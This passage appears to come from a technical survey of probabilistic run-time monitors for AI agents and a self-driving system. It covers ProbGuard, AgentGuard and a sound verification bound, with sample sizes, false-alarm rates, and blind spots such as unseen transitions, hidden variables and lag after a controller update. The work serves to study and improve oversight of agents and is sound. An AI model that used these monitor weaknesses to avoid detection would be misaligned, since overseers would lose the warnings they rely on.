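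Wang and colleagues also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. The monitor warned before every violation, and the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead. That warning required a threshold of 0.7, at which the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%. At 0.3, there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation.

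Thirty runs are too few for a guarantee. Wang and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the chain's answer to be accurate to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. The required number grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly errors in single transitions affect the final probability. In the driving scenarios, this factor is between $10^7$ and $10^8$ because the car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9% of steps, so certifying the full model is impractical. A weaker guarantee takes 185 to 1,016 runs, but it covers only the property being monitored and treats any transition missing from the data as impossible. ProbGuard as tested therefore gives a warning rather than a guarantee. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also calls ProbGuard's output a warning.

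*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) learns an MDP while the agent is working. In its example, the agent repairs software. The MDP's states are phases such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, and its actions are calls to 14 tools. A background program updates the transition frequencies, and Storm computes quantities such as the highest probability of a successful repair. A very low probability, or a high expected number of further steps, can trigger an alert to a person or stop the agent.

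Koohestani presents a working prototype but no measured results. The prototype uses point estimates without ranges, and developers have to define the states by hand. Because the model is an MDP, the highest probability of success is calculated for the best possible choice of tools, and the agent may choose much worse ones. To predict the agent's own success, the program would have to include how often the agent picks each tool. AgentGuard can therefore support alerts but not guarantees, and Koohestani acknowledges that run-time verification can't prove anything about paths the system has not observed.

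A rigorous bound for such agents is possible if the question is narrower. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) starts from written security rules and components that sometimes err, such as a detector of personal data. It computes an upper limit on the probability that the agent breaks a rule, without predicting the agent's behaviour. The limit holds however the errors are correlated. Suppose that a leak gets through only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of leaks. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of leaks get through, but a sound bound has to allow for both detectors missing the same leaks, in which case 5% get through.

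### What a learned model can leave out

Confidence levels account only for the chance of an unrepresentative sample, not for mistakes in the structure of the model, which more data of the same kind may not correct.

The data may not include a dangerous state at all. Thirty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. The two shields based on interval MDPs avoid part of this problem by requiring a complete list of possible transitions, so an unobserved outcome still gets a probability range. If the list omits a transition, the model assigns it a probability of 0, and the stated confidence doesn't account for the omission. ProbGuard's added counts help only with transitions between states already in the model.

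Hidden variables are harder to detect. In the stove example, the model records whether the robot has been away for too long, but not how long it has been away so far. Suppose half of its absences last one minute and the other half run past the ten-minute limit. The fitted chain predicts a violation with probability 0.5 for as long as the robot is out of the kitchen. But after two minutes, a violation is certain unless someone intervenes. Recording more runs would only confirm the 0.5, because the error comes from treating different situations as the same state. Wang and colleagues point out that their sample-size calculation doesn't cover this kind of error.

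The controller may also change after the data were collected. An MDP of the environment can remain valid because the probabilities that follow each action stay the same, although a new controller may enter states for which there is little data. A Markov chain fitted to an agent's runs describes the agent and its surroundings together, so a new language model, prompt or tool can make it obsolete. ProbGuard does not update its chain during monitoring. AgentGuard does, but with simple frequencies, old observations can outweigh new ones for a long time. If an update raises an agent's failure rate at some step from 1% to 10%, the estimate after 900 old observations and 100 new ones is only 1.9%. Discarding the old observations would remove the lag, but the remaining 100 would give the new rate only to within about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence.
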